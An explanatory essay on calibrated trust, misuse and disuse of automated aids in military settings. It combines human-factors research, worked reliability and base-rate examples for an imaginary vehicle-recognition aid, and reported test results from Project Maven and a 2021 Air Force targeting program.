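# Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse of automation as concepts for military AI

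## What calibrated trust, misuse, disuse and abuse mean

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies people working with equipment. Researchers in this field also distinguish three problems with how people use or introduce automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who must work with the result. Researchers developed these ideas mostly in factories, cockpits and control rooms. They matter to armed forces because military crews now work with many automated aids, which are systems that inform, advise or act for a person who remains responsible for the decision.

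A crew has to judge how far to trust an aid that is sometimes wrong. In an imaginary case, a reconnaissance crew has an aid that marks the vehicles it finds in a camera picture and names their types. The aid names the type correctly 90 times in 100 when a vehicle stands in the open, and 60 times in 100 when trees or netting partly hide it. The crew, judging by eye, is right 80 times in 100 in the open and 70 under cover. If half the vehicles stand in the open, the aid and the crew are each right 75 times in 100 overall. The commander's choice between them still matters, though the averages don't show it. Following the aid in the open and the crew under cover gives 80 correct in 100, and doing the reverse gives 70.

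The aid's figures of 90 and 60 are its reliability, which is how often it is right at a stated function under stated conditions. A reliability figure means very little without the function and the conditions.

### Trust and reliance

Some researchers have defined trust as an act or a willingness to act. Lee and See (2004), in their review *Trust in automation*, define it as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, so a gunner who accepts the aid's label without looking for himself is relying on the aid whether or not he trusts it.

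Lee and See take the distinction from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The crew believes that the aid did well last week, expects it to serve them today, intends to follow its labels, and then does or does not follow them. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the aid on and the operator's confidence in his own skill also affect the intention. Lack of time or a wrong setting can stop the crew from acting on it.

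People's self-confidence has a large effect on how much they trust and use automation. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another study, experimenters built an automated system from the participants' own behaviour, so that its performance matched theirs exactly, but the participants had more confidence in themselves than in the system.

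Workload has the opposite effect. People who had several tasks besides watching a highly reliable automated system tended to miss its failures, while people who only had to watch it caught almost all of them. Researchers found the same result with experienced pilots and with rarer faults, which they tested because they suspected that inexperience or unrealistically frequent faults explained the misses.

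This makes a crew hard to judge, because one that accepts every label under fire may trust the aid completely or may have serious doubts and no time to act on them. Teaching the crew more about the aid's weaknesses would help correct blind trust but would not give the crew more time.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a rival model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman in which trust is the reliability that a person predicts for the system in a given situation, rather than an attitude. Trust defined this way is easy to compare with capability because both are probabilities. An attitude has no units, so somebody must first choose how to express it as a number. For the imaginary crew, a convenient choice is the number of labels in 100 that it expects to be right.

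### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out the four categories in *Humans and Automation*, starting with *use*, which means operators choosing to switch automation on or off. Lee and Moray's laboratory studies of trust in the early 1990s are an example. Participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, and could put each of its three subsystems under manual or automatic control whenever they liked. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, some participants tended to choose manual control and others automatic, and they seldom changed a choice within a session, even after a subsystem had failed.

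*Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, and the term does not imply malice. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound for Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew had not stepped in. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line listed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the company for failing to prepare its officers properly.

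*Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. False alarms are a common cause, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate, which is how often the event to be detected occurs. Suppose a fire alarm catches 99 fires in 100 and gives a false alarm on one in 100 days without a fire. If a fire breaks out on one day in 1,000, then over 1,000 days the alarm will sound about once for a fire and about ten times for nothing. People who learn to ignore such an alarm are responding to its record of false alarms, but they may then sleep through a real fire.

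*Abuse* occurs when designers automate functions, and managers put the result into service, without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the automation does not cover. One example is the Washington Metro, whose operations control centre in November 1995 forbade controllers to let train operators drive manually except in an emergency. On the evening of 6 January 1996, snow fell and trains began to slide past station platforms. One controller told investigators that he had asked several times between 10:00 and 10:30 for permission to allow manual driving, and that his superintendent had refused each time. At about 10:40 a train under automatic control ran through Shady Grove station and hit a standing train about 470 feet into the yard beyond, killing its operator. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train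 T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) attributed the probable cause to the authority's management and board, which had made automatic operation the standard in all weathers before they understood the limits of the train control system, and had not let controllers use their own judgement.

The operator of that train had very little choice about relying on the automation, though from outside he seemed to rely on it when he should not have. Parasuraman and Riley's point that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse is therefore important to anyone assessing a crew. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 are a military counterpart.

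The definitions leave open whether misuse requires a bad outcome. Lee and See describe misuse and disuse as failures that occur when people rely on automation wrongly or reject what it can do. Dzindolet and colleagues judge the decision. Relying on an aid is misuse when ignoring it would have served the person's interests better, and ignoring it is disuse when relying on it would have. The second reading is more useful for assessing a crew, provided the assessor judges the decision by what the crew could expect beforehand. If the imaginary crew follows the aid in the open and gets one of the ten wrong labels in 100, it has had bad luck. If it follows the aid under cover, where its own eyes are more accurate, it has misused the aid even if the label happens to be right.

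### Trust plotted against capability

Bonnie Muir was one of the first researchers to study trust in automation as a subject of its own. In 1987 she applied psychologists' writing on trust between people to machines. Lee and See cite that work as a source for the term *calibration*, the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Some critics question whether calibration is the right goal, but most discussion of appropriate trust starts from it.

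Lee and See illustrate calibration with a graph that has capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse. Neither outcome is certain, because reliance also depends on factors other than trust.

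Suppose the imaginary crew expects 75 labels in 100 to be right, wherever the vehicle stands. That matches the aid's average accuracy over all vehicles, but it is wrong for every vehicle the crew meets. The crew's trust is 15 points below the diagonal in the open, where the aid gets 90 labels in 100 right, and 15 points above it under cover, where the aid gets 60 right.

This crew also lacks what Lee and See call *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, as when a crew's trust rises only from 74 to 78 while the aid's reliability rises from 60 to 90. Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration. Trust of 70 under cover and 100 in the open would match the 30-point difference in reliability but be ten points too high in both places.

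*Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or modes of an aid rather than to the whole system. For example, a crew may accept the aid's marks for vehicle locations but check every label for vehicle type.

*Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment and between situations. A crew's trust has this quality when the crew starts checking labels as the column enters woodland and checks them less after leaving it.

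Laboratory evidence suggests that people manage functional specificity fairly well in simple plants. In the pasteurisation studies and similar work, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Temporal specificity seems harder. Trust keeps declining for a while after a fault and recovers gradually once the fault is gone. Lee and Moray fitted this pattern with a time-series model in which a fault's effect on trust is largest at once and then fades exponentially. The model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. So a crew's trust in an aid partly reflects how the aid behaved earlier, when the light and the ground may have been different.

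Trust does not change linearly with reliability. An automated system's worst behavior has a large effect on trust, and poor early performance leaves trust lower even after the system improves. Some studies found that trust fell quickly below a certain level of reliability, but they variously put that level at 90%, 70% and 60%, and Lee and See conclude that no single figure applies in every case. People's responses also depend on when failures happen, how serious their consequences are and what the operator expected. An army therefore cannot set one reliability figure for every aid and assume that crews will trust any aid that meets it.

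### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that a crew can use to decide how far to trust an aid. Lee and Moray had identified these in 1992.

*Performance* information covers what the automation does now and has done in the past. For the vehicle aid, this is its record of right and wrong labels. *Process* information covers how the automation works and whether that suits the situation. A crew that knows an aid picks out vehicles by their heat would know to be careful when the ground is as warm as the engines. *Purpose* information covers what the designers built the automation for, and so whether the crew is using it as intended. An aid designed to recognise tanks on open plains may do badly among trucks in a town, however good its record on the plains.

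The scheme has a parallel in research on trust between people, where ability, integrity and benevolence play similar roles. A machine has no intentions, so benevolence does not carry over directly. The designers' intention takes its place, provided the operators have been told what it was.

Trust in people often starts from observed behaviour and only later becomes a general faith in the person, but trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. A crew that receives a new aid has no experience of it, only a briefing and a manual that are mostly about its purpose, so the crew's early trust has to rest on what the makers and the army have said. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of this kind of trust.

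People also reason from one kind of information to another. Someone who sees an aid fail in fog may infer something about how it works, and someone who knows how it works can predict that failure. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information but can collapse when it rests on only one. Trust also depends on predictability. A small fault with erratic effects reduced operators' trust more than a large fault with a constant error, and people will keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, since they can work around an error they foresee.

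### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

More recent writing on artificial intelligence often uses the terms automation bias and algorithm aversion where the older literature uses misuse and disuse. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act when the aid gives no alert. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, used it to describe people who let a machine's cue replace looking for information and thinking it through. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than the alternative.

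Dzindolet and colleagues report experiments that produced both patterns with the same kind of task. Participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for three quarters of a second each. Roughly half the photographs contained a soldier, more or less camouflaged. In one experiment, participants saw whether a "contrast detector" had detected a soldier before they answered, and they knew that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, regardless of group, and the researchers took this to show more misuse than disuse. That probably overstates the misuse, because people may well misjudge the same photographs as the detector, so some of the errors would have happened without it.

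In the companion studies, participants answered before seeing the detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly drawn pictures, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct one. Even among those who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. In one of these studies, nearly a quarter of the participants explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves. The order of advice and answer may explain the difference between the experiments, as Dzindolet and colleagues suggest, but the comparison is indirect because one experiment measured errors on each picture and the other measured a single choice at the end.

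Bias and aversion are tendencies in people, whereas misuse and disuse are judgments about particular acts of reliance and depend on what the aid could do at the time. If the imaginary crew accepts every label out of habit, it has automation bias everywhere, but it misuses the aid only under tree cover, because in the open the aid does better than the crew. A crew can also misuse the aid without being biased. If it has read in the manual that the aid is right 95 times in 100 everywhere, and has thought about this carefully, it will still rely on the aid too much under the trees.

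Disuse is also different from aversion. A crew that dislikes the aid and ignores it while under cover is averse to it but does nothing wrong. A crew that would gladly use it in the open but has no time to switch it on has no aversion, yet the aid still goes to waste. Inflated expectations can also cause disuse. Lee and See cite evidence that people who expect perfect automation may stop using it when they find that it makes mistakes.

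People who are disposed to trust automation don't necessarily misuse it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire meant to measure their general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

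### Fixed-rule and learned aids

Most of this research was done on controllers, autopilots and alarms. These were fixed-rule aids, which behaved according to rules their designers wrote. A learned aid gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody writes a rule for, say, telling a tank from a truck. To make an image classifier, engineers collect many correctly labelled pictures and run a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's labels mostly match the correct ones. They make language models by applying a similar procedure to text.

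An aid that follows fixed rules can still be complex, and its owners can still misunderstand it. The Washington Metro's train control followed fixed rules, and its managers misjudged it. But an engineer could have found the mismatch between the automatic control and the cars' braking before the snow fell, by comparing the control's design with the brakes' performance. Such process information is scarce for a learned aid. An engineer can tell the crew what pictures were used in training and how the training worked. From this the crew can guess that unfamiliar vehicles will cause trouble, but they can seldom predict which picture the aid will mislabel next. Many learned aids attach a confidence score to each output, but the model itself produces that score, and 0.9 can't be taken to mean that such labels are right 90 times in 100 unless somebody has checked.

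The crew must rely mainly on performance information, which holds only for conditions like those in which it was collected. Purpose information helps less than it would with a fixed-rule aid, because a learned aid can fail at tasks that are well within the use its designers intended.

This affects the standard itself, because Lee and See's graph compares trust with true capability, and an assessor can't use it without knowing the aid's true capability. With a fixed-rule aid, a tester can tell from the rules which conditions matter. With a learned aid, they may be conditions that nobody thought to record. The vehicle aid's 90 correct labels in 100 in the open could be an average of 98 for five vehicles in six and 50 for the rest, which differ in some detail of paint or camera angle that the crew would never notice. On any overall test, a crew that expects 90 would then sit exactly on the graph's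 diagonal, where trust matches capability, yet it would overtrust the aid by 40 points each time one of those vehicles appeared. The crew could not correct this by taking more care, because somebody would first have to find out that those vehicles are different.

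## Establishing how reliable the aid is, function by function and condition by condition

Before anyone can measure how often an aid is right, someone must decide what job it does, under what conditions, and what counts as success.

### The function and the measure of success

"Vehicle recognition" can mean detecting that something is there, identifying it as a tank, or judging whether the tank can still fight. An aid's good record at one of these functions is weak evidence of how well it performs the others. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video by machine learning, is an example. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, told The Wire China that when the US military first used Maven's algorithms in Ukraine, they could not pick out tanks that had lost their turrets. Users therefore could not rely on the algorithms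 to assess damage after a strike.

Sometimes a crew needs an aid only for an easy function. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss a war at sea in which civilian ships have had time to leave the area. Officials argued to Manson that an algorithm is good enough there if it shows that a vessel is present, even if it can't identify the ship or sometimes loses track of it. The same algorithm would be dangerous in a city.

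Narrow functions are also easier to test and to check in use. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that operators can second-guess an aid with a narrow use because they still have a fairly good idea of what its results should look like.

The way success is measured can change an aid's reliability score as much as the function being tested. Maven's first algorithms, which its team took to Somalia, examined each frame of video separately. Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the labels flickered on and off because the algorithms found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Suppose a camera takes 25 frames in a second and an algorithm finds a truck in 15 of them. The algorithm is right 60% of the time if every frame is scored, but 100% of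 the time if one detection per vehicle is enough. Both figures are correct, but nobody can compare either with a crew's expectations without knowing the scoring rule.

Speed is another measure, and people can easily assume that a fast aid is also accurate. According to a review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into a drone's view, while Maven detected him in under a second when its team ran the same video. That is a real advantage, but the comparison used only one video. The US defence department has also claimed that new software, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, a 2026 article on AI and the law of targeting, object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not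 make the information more accurate.

Testers also need to know what each picture shows. Maven's managers first asked volunteers from the armed services to label images. Manson told The Wire China that the volunteers were inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. If 5 labels in 100 in a test set are wrong at random, an aid that is right 95 times in 100 will score only about 90.5, because testers will mark some of its correct answers as mistakes. But if the labellers overlook the same camouflaged vehicles as the aid, it will score too high, because testers will count those misses as correct answers.

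### One overall figure or a table by condition

Suppose the reconnaissance crew replaces its aid with one that has a simpler function, labeling each vehicle as military or civilian. A label counts as a success if it matches what the vehicle was. The aid's makers test it on 1,000 images, each of a different vehicle.

| Condition | Images | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 700 | 665 | 95% |
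| Snow | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| New camouflage | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 825 | 82.5% |

The overall figure is an average of the three accuracies, weighted by each condition's share of the images: 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 82.5. The testers chose those shares, and conditions in the field may differ. If in January the crew meets 20% of its vehicles in clear view, 70% in snow and 10% in the new camouflage, the aid will be right 65% of the time, although the aid itself has not changed. Anyone with the table can redo this calculation for another season or front, but the separate accuracies cannot be recovered from the overall figure alone.

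A crew that expects the aid to be 82.5% reliable in every condition will be wrong in each of them, just as it was when it expected 75% from its old aid. The largest error comes with the new camouflage, where the crew trusts the aid 42.5 percentage points too much.

Overall figures can even rank two aids in the wrong order. A rival aid might be right 97% of the time in clear view, 65% in snow and 45% against the new camouflage, better than the first aid in every condition. If its makers tested it on a harder mix of 300 clear images, 500 snowy ones and 200 with the new camouflage, it would label 706 of the 1,000 correctly. A buyer who compared its 70.6% with the first aid's 82.5% would choose the worse aid.

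A single figure is still useful to an office that buys aids for a known mix of conditions, provided the figure is an average over that mix and the office tests every candidate on the same images. A single figure may also be the best a crew can use if it can't tell the conditions apart. A crew can see snow, but it may have no way of knowing that a paint pattern is new to the aid. A commander can still learn from the camouflage row how badly the aid might perform, but the crew can act on that information only when it recognises the pattern.

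An accuracy of 40% is worse than tossing a coin. An aid can do this badly when something in the pictures biases it towards the wrong answer. Few civilian cars have military camouflage, so most of its errors here are probably military vehicles that it labels civilian. Such a miss lowers accuracy as much as a false alarm over a farmer's truck does, though the consequences are very different.

### What a flag is worth when military vehicles are rare

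Testers separately report the share of military vehicles the aid catches and the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags as military. Suppose that in clear view the imaginary aid catches 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. The crew watches 10,000 vehicles pass on a road in clear weather, and 2% of them are military.

Of the 10,000 vehicles, 200 are military, of which the aid flags 190 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 civilian vehicles, or 5%. Only 190 of its 680 flags are right, about 28%. The aid has still labelled 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, which matches its 95% test result. Most of its flags are wrong because civilian vehicles are so common on this road that 5% of them outnumber the military vehicles it flags.

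Bayes' theorem gives the proportion of the aid's flags that are right. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military (the base rate), *s* the share of military vehicles that the aid catches and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, this proportion is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *s* and *f* stay the same, the proportion falls as *p* falls. If 95% of the flags are right when half the vehicles are military, as they might be in a test set, 83% are right when a fifth are.

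Snow makes the problem much worse. If the aid catches 60% of military vehicles in snow and wrongly flags 40% of civilian ones, it raises 4,040 flags on the same traffic, and only 120 of them are right. A flagged vehicle then has a 3% chance of being military, compared with the 2% the crew could have assumed without the aid.

High accuracy can also be worthless at a low base rate. A machine that labelled every vehicle on this road civilian would be right 98% of the time but would never find a target. For 90% of the aid's flags to be correct here while it still catches 95% of military vehicles, its makers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.2%.

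An assessor therefore needs to ask about trust in each label separately, because a single question such as "how much do you trust the aid?" would hide the difference between them. On the road in clear weather, a crew should expect about 28 in 100 "military" labels to be right. Only 10 of the 9,320 vehicles that the aid labels "civilian" are military, so the crew should expect more than 99 in 100 of those labels to be right.

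Published figures for real systems often mix these measures. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. This is the share of flags that were false, and the imaginary aid's share would be higher on the road even in good weather. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching a ten-by-ten-kilometre area would give analysts 1,000 false detections to dismiss. Nobody can calculate accuracy from either figure without knowing how many real targets there were and how many Maven missed.

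### How many trials each condition needs

The accuracies in the imaginary aid's table are estimates. If the aid's true accuracy in snow is 60%, it might label 55 images correctly in one set of 100 snowy images and 66 in another. Statisticians usually describe this spread with a 95% margin, which is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a proportion *p* and *n* independent trials. For 60% and 100 trials, the margin is about 10 points either way. If a tester sees 60 correct labels in 100, the true accuracy probably lies between 50% and 70%, so the aid might be no more accurate than a coin toss.

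The makers used 200 snowy images, which brings the margin down to about 7 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many images. The overall figure of 82.5% is the least useful to the crew, but it is more precise than the figures for snow and camouflage. Its margin is only about 2 points because it comes from all 1,000 images.

Rare failures need even more trials. Suppose an aid gets through 300 trials without labelling an ambulance as military. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of a clean run, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The testers therefore can't rule out a failure rate near 1%, which would mean about one wrong label every two weeks for a crew that meets 50 ambulances a week. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*, so showing that an aid fails less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 clean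 trials.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but pictures of the same vehicle usually aren't. If the aid mislabels a truck in one frame, it will probably mislabel it in the next. Suppose the testers' 100 snowy pictures show only ten vehicles, ten times each, and the results for pictures of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 pictures then give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error at 60% grows from 10 points to about 23. Testers can easily make the mistake of counting video frames as independent trials, because a few seconds of film supply 100 of them.

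Each condition that varies multiplies the number of trials needed. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of ground, five types of vehicle and two cameras make 120 combinations. At 100 trials each, the testers need 12,000 independent, correctly labelled pictures, and the margin of error for many combinations will still be about ten percentage points. Armed forces may not keep the recordings they need. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when Maven's staff tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

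With a fixed-rule aid, testers can avoid much of this work by reading the rules. If an alarm should sound when an engine passes 120 degrees, a few trials just below and just above that temperature and a check of the sensor will cover most of what they need. With a learned aid, testers have no such boundary to test, and good results at noon and at dusk don't guarantee a good result in the late afternoon.

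### The Air Force test of 2021 and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

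The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a tested accuracy. Defense One gives no accuracy for the original sensor, so the size of the fall is unknown. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but the original account mentions only a change in the data, not a field trial. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account can't show which change caused the low accuracy. It also rests on a general's remarks and gives no number of trials. The account is good evidence that a program's confidence can stay high when its accuracy is low, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often other programs fail.

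The best-known figures for Maven are also second-hand. In *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article, York (2024) credits Bloomberg with the finding that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow, though snow may lower their accuracy too. A commander therefore could not tell from these figures whether soldiers or Maven would do better in snow, or by how much.

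Accounts from 2026 describe other conditions in which detection got worse. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the companies that made the algorithms retrain them. The scores began to recover, though Manson doesn't say how far. She also says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance. That is hard to reconcile with the 84% figure for soldiers, unless somebody measured the soldiers separately or later.

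Kraus lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard among Maven's users, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. Manson describes recognition at sea as a remaining weak point. In 2023 the Americans began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and they have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But she told The Wire China that accuracy is still below what anyone would want, and that on a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition has not worked well on the drones for which the Pentagon wanted it.

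Most of these reports are not independent, because the 2026 accounts all draw on Manson's book and interviews, and the 2024 figures come from Bloomberg, where she works. Outsiders can't easily check them because, as Kraus notes, the government has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years. The companies have also since retrained some of the algorithms. An assessor could reasonably conclude that a change in scenery can cut an algorithm's accuracy by half or more, but should not use 30% as the figure for a system in service today.

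### Why the list of conditions is never complete

Fixed-rule aids can also fail in conditions their users were not warned about. Manson told Hendrix about American forces in Afghanistan in 2001 who called in a strike with a device whose battery ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans using it. The device was designed to reset this way, so an engineer could have found the danger beforehand, as with the Washington Metro's train control.

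Nobody can check a learned aid in the same way, because it may use any patterns that gave the right labels in training. Those patterns may stop working when the pictures in service differ from those in training, as in the Philippine jungle or the Ukrainian snow. This problem is called distribution shift. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) give a civilian example in *Trusted Partners*. Investigators of a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona found that Uber's self-driving system recognised pedestrians very well in simulations but did poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by walking alongside a bicycle.

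More training pictures would help, but armed forces often can't get them. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, told Defense One that an algorithm becomes brittle when its training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A car maker can film pedestrians from any angle, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce. Developers sometimes add artificial images made from real ones. Testers who do the same must then ask whether the aid's results on images with artificial snow hold for real snow.

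An aid can also learn a cue that has nothing to do with its function. Suppose the makers of the imaginary aid photographed most of the military vehicles on a muddy training ground and most of the civilian ones on paved roads. The aid could then do well by telling mud from tarmac. If the makers set aside a random tenth of their pictures for testing, those pictures will contain the same cue, so the aid will pass the test but fail when military vehicles drive through a town.

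Testers can check whether the aid relies on the background by keeping every picture from one place out of its training data, then testing it on those pictures. They can also cut vehicles out of their pictures and paste them onto other backgrounds. If the aid's labels change with the background, it has been using the wrong cue. Both methods work only for cues that somebody suspects, and even twenty yes-or-no features of a scene, such as whether the road is wet or the sun is low, give more than a million combinations.

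An enemy can deliberately add to the conditions in which an aid is unreliable. Konaev and colleagues describe an algorithm that mistook an image of a turtle for a gun after pixel changes invisible to people, and they warn that an attacker can also corrupt the data from which an aid learns. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reported that the Pentagon was worried that deception could make a program detect targets that weren't there or miss real ones.

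Deception also makes averages less useful. Only 100 of the imaginary aid's 1,000 test images showed the new camouflage, so its low accuracy on them had little effect on its overall score. An enemy who discovers the weakness can paint every vehicle that way, and the aid's accuracy on those vehicles will be 40%. Testers can look for such weaknesses first by trying to fool the aid themselves, but if they fail, they have shown only that their own tricks didn't work. Enemies have also used decoys against fixed-rule aids, though an engineer who knows the rules can often work out which decoys are likely to succeed.

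### Testing the aid with its crew

Operational testing means trying equipment with ordinary troops in conditions close to those of war. For an aid built with machine learning, this can expose conditions missing from the developers' stored images, such as dirty lenses, poor radio links and tired operators. A committee of the US National Academies that studied how the Air Force tests AI concluded that a system's future users, its developers and the official testers all help to decide how much testing is enough. The committee also expected users to compare the system's performance with what they had before AI. Testers therefore need to measure the crew's performance without the aid, on the same vehicles and in the same conditions.

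Shoker and Dorsey argue that a model should be tested together with its data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work, because a model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may do very differently when people have seconds to judge each output. Much of their criticism concerns large language models, which companies mostly test in controlled settings that have little in common with a military headquarters.

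The combined result of crew and aid matters most to anyone affected by a strike, but anyone assessing trust in the aid also needs the aid's own results. Suppose a crew and its aid together label 80% of vehicles correctly in an exercise. The crew may have followed a mediocre aid too readily, ignored a good one, or used a fair one well. Testers can't tell which from the combined figure, but they can if they also record the aid's label for each vehicle, the crew's answer without the aid, the vehicle's true identity, the weather and the terrain.

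Such tests take time and staff, and in the United States both may be getting scarcer. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back testing and evaluation of major weapons systems, which makes it harder to assure that systems with AI will work as promised. If nobody has tested a condition, the assessor should leave its row in the table blank rather than enter the overall figure. Otherwise, crews will learn in action how reliable the aid is under that condition. Manson told Hendrix that operators too often discover the worst cases this way.

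## Deciding when relying on the aid is right

An assessor needs a standard of correct use to judge whether a crew was wrong to rely on an aid. That standard depends on how reliable the aid is, how often the crew would be right without it, and how serious each kind of error is.

### The aid compared with the analyst

Suppose an analyst works with the imaginary aid that labels vehicles as military or civilian. When he judges by eye, he is right 80% of the time in every condition. The aid is right 95% of the time in clear view, 60% in snow and 40% against the new camouflage. The table shows how many correct labels each of four policies would give on the makers' 1,000 test images.

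| Policy | Clear view (700) | Snow (200) | New camouflage (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the aid | 560 | 160 | 80 | 800 |
| Always follow it | 665 | 120 | 40 | 825 |
| Follow it except in snow | 665 | 160 | 40 | 865 |
| Follow it only in clear view | 665 | 160 | 80 | 905 |

If all errors are equally serious, the analyst should follow the aid only when it is more likely than he is to be right about the image in front of him. That means relying on the aid in clear view and on his own eyes elsewhere, which gives 905 correct labels. The aid is better on average, but following it everywhere gives only 25 more correct labels than ignoring it, and 80 fewer than relying on it only in clear view.

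The standard depends on the person as well as the aid. In snow, a trainee who is right only 55% of the time should follow the aid, but the more accurate analyst would be misusing it by doing so. An assessor therefore can't identify misuse from a log of accepted labels unless they also know how accurate each person is without the aid.

### Conditions the analyst cannot see

To get 905 labels right, the analyst must know which condition each image falls under. Suppose he can recognise snow but cannot tell when a paint pattern is new to the aid. He then has to treat the 800 images without snow the same way. The aid is right on 705 of them, or 88%, compared with his own 80%, so he should follow it on all 800. His best available policy gives 865 correct labels.

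On the 100 camouflage images, the operator trusts the aid to be right 88% of the time, but it is right only 40% of the time. He gets 40 of them right by relying on it and would have got 80 right by judging them himself. Yet 88% is the aid's accuracy across all the images he can't tell apart, and he could not do better with what he knows, because an operator's trust can be no more specific than the cues he can see.

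Urging this analyst to be more sceptical would make his labelling less accurate. If he stopped following the aid on images without snow, he would lose 65 correct labels. Teaching him to recognise the new pattern would gain him 40.

The analyst's policy also depends on how common the camouflage is. It appears in one in eight of the images without snow. If the enemy painted it on more than about 27% of the vehicles in those images, the aid's accuracy on them would fall below 80% and the analyst should stop following it. But he couldn't tell from the pictures that this had happened.

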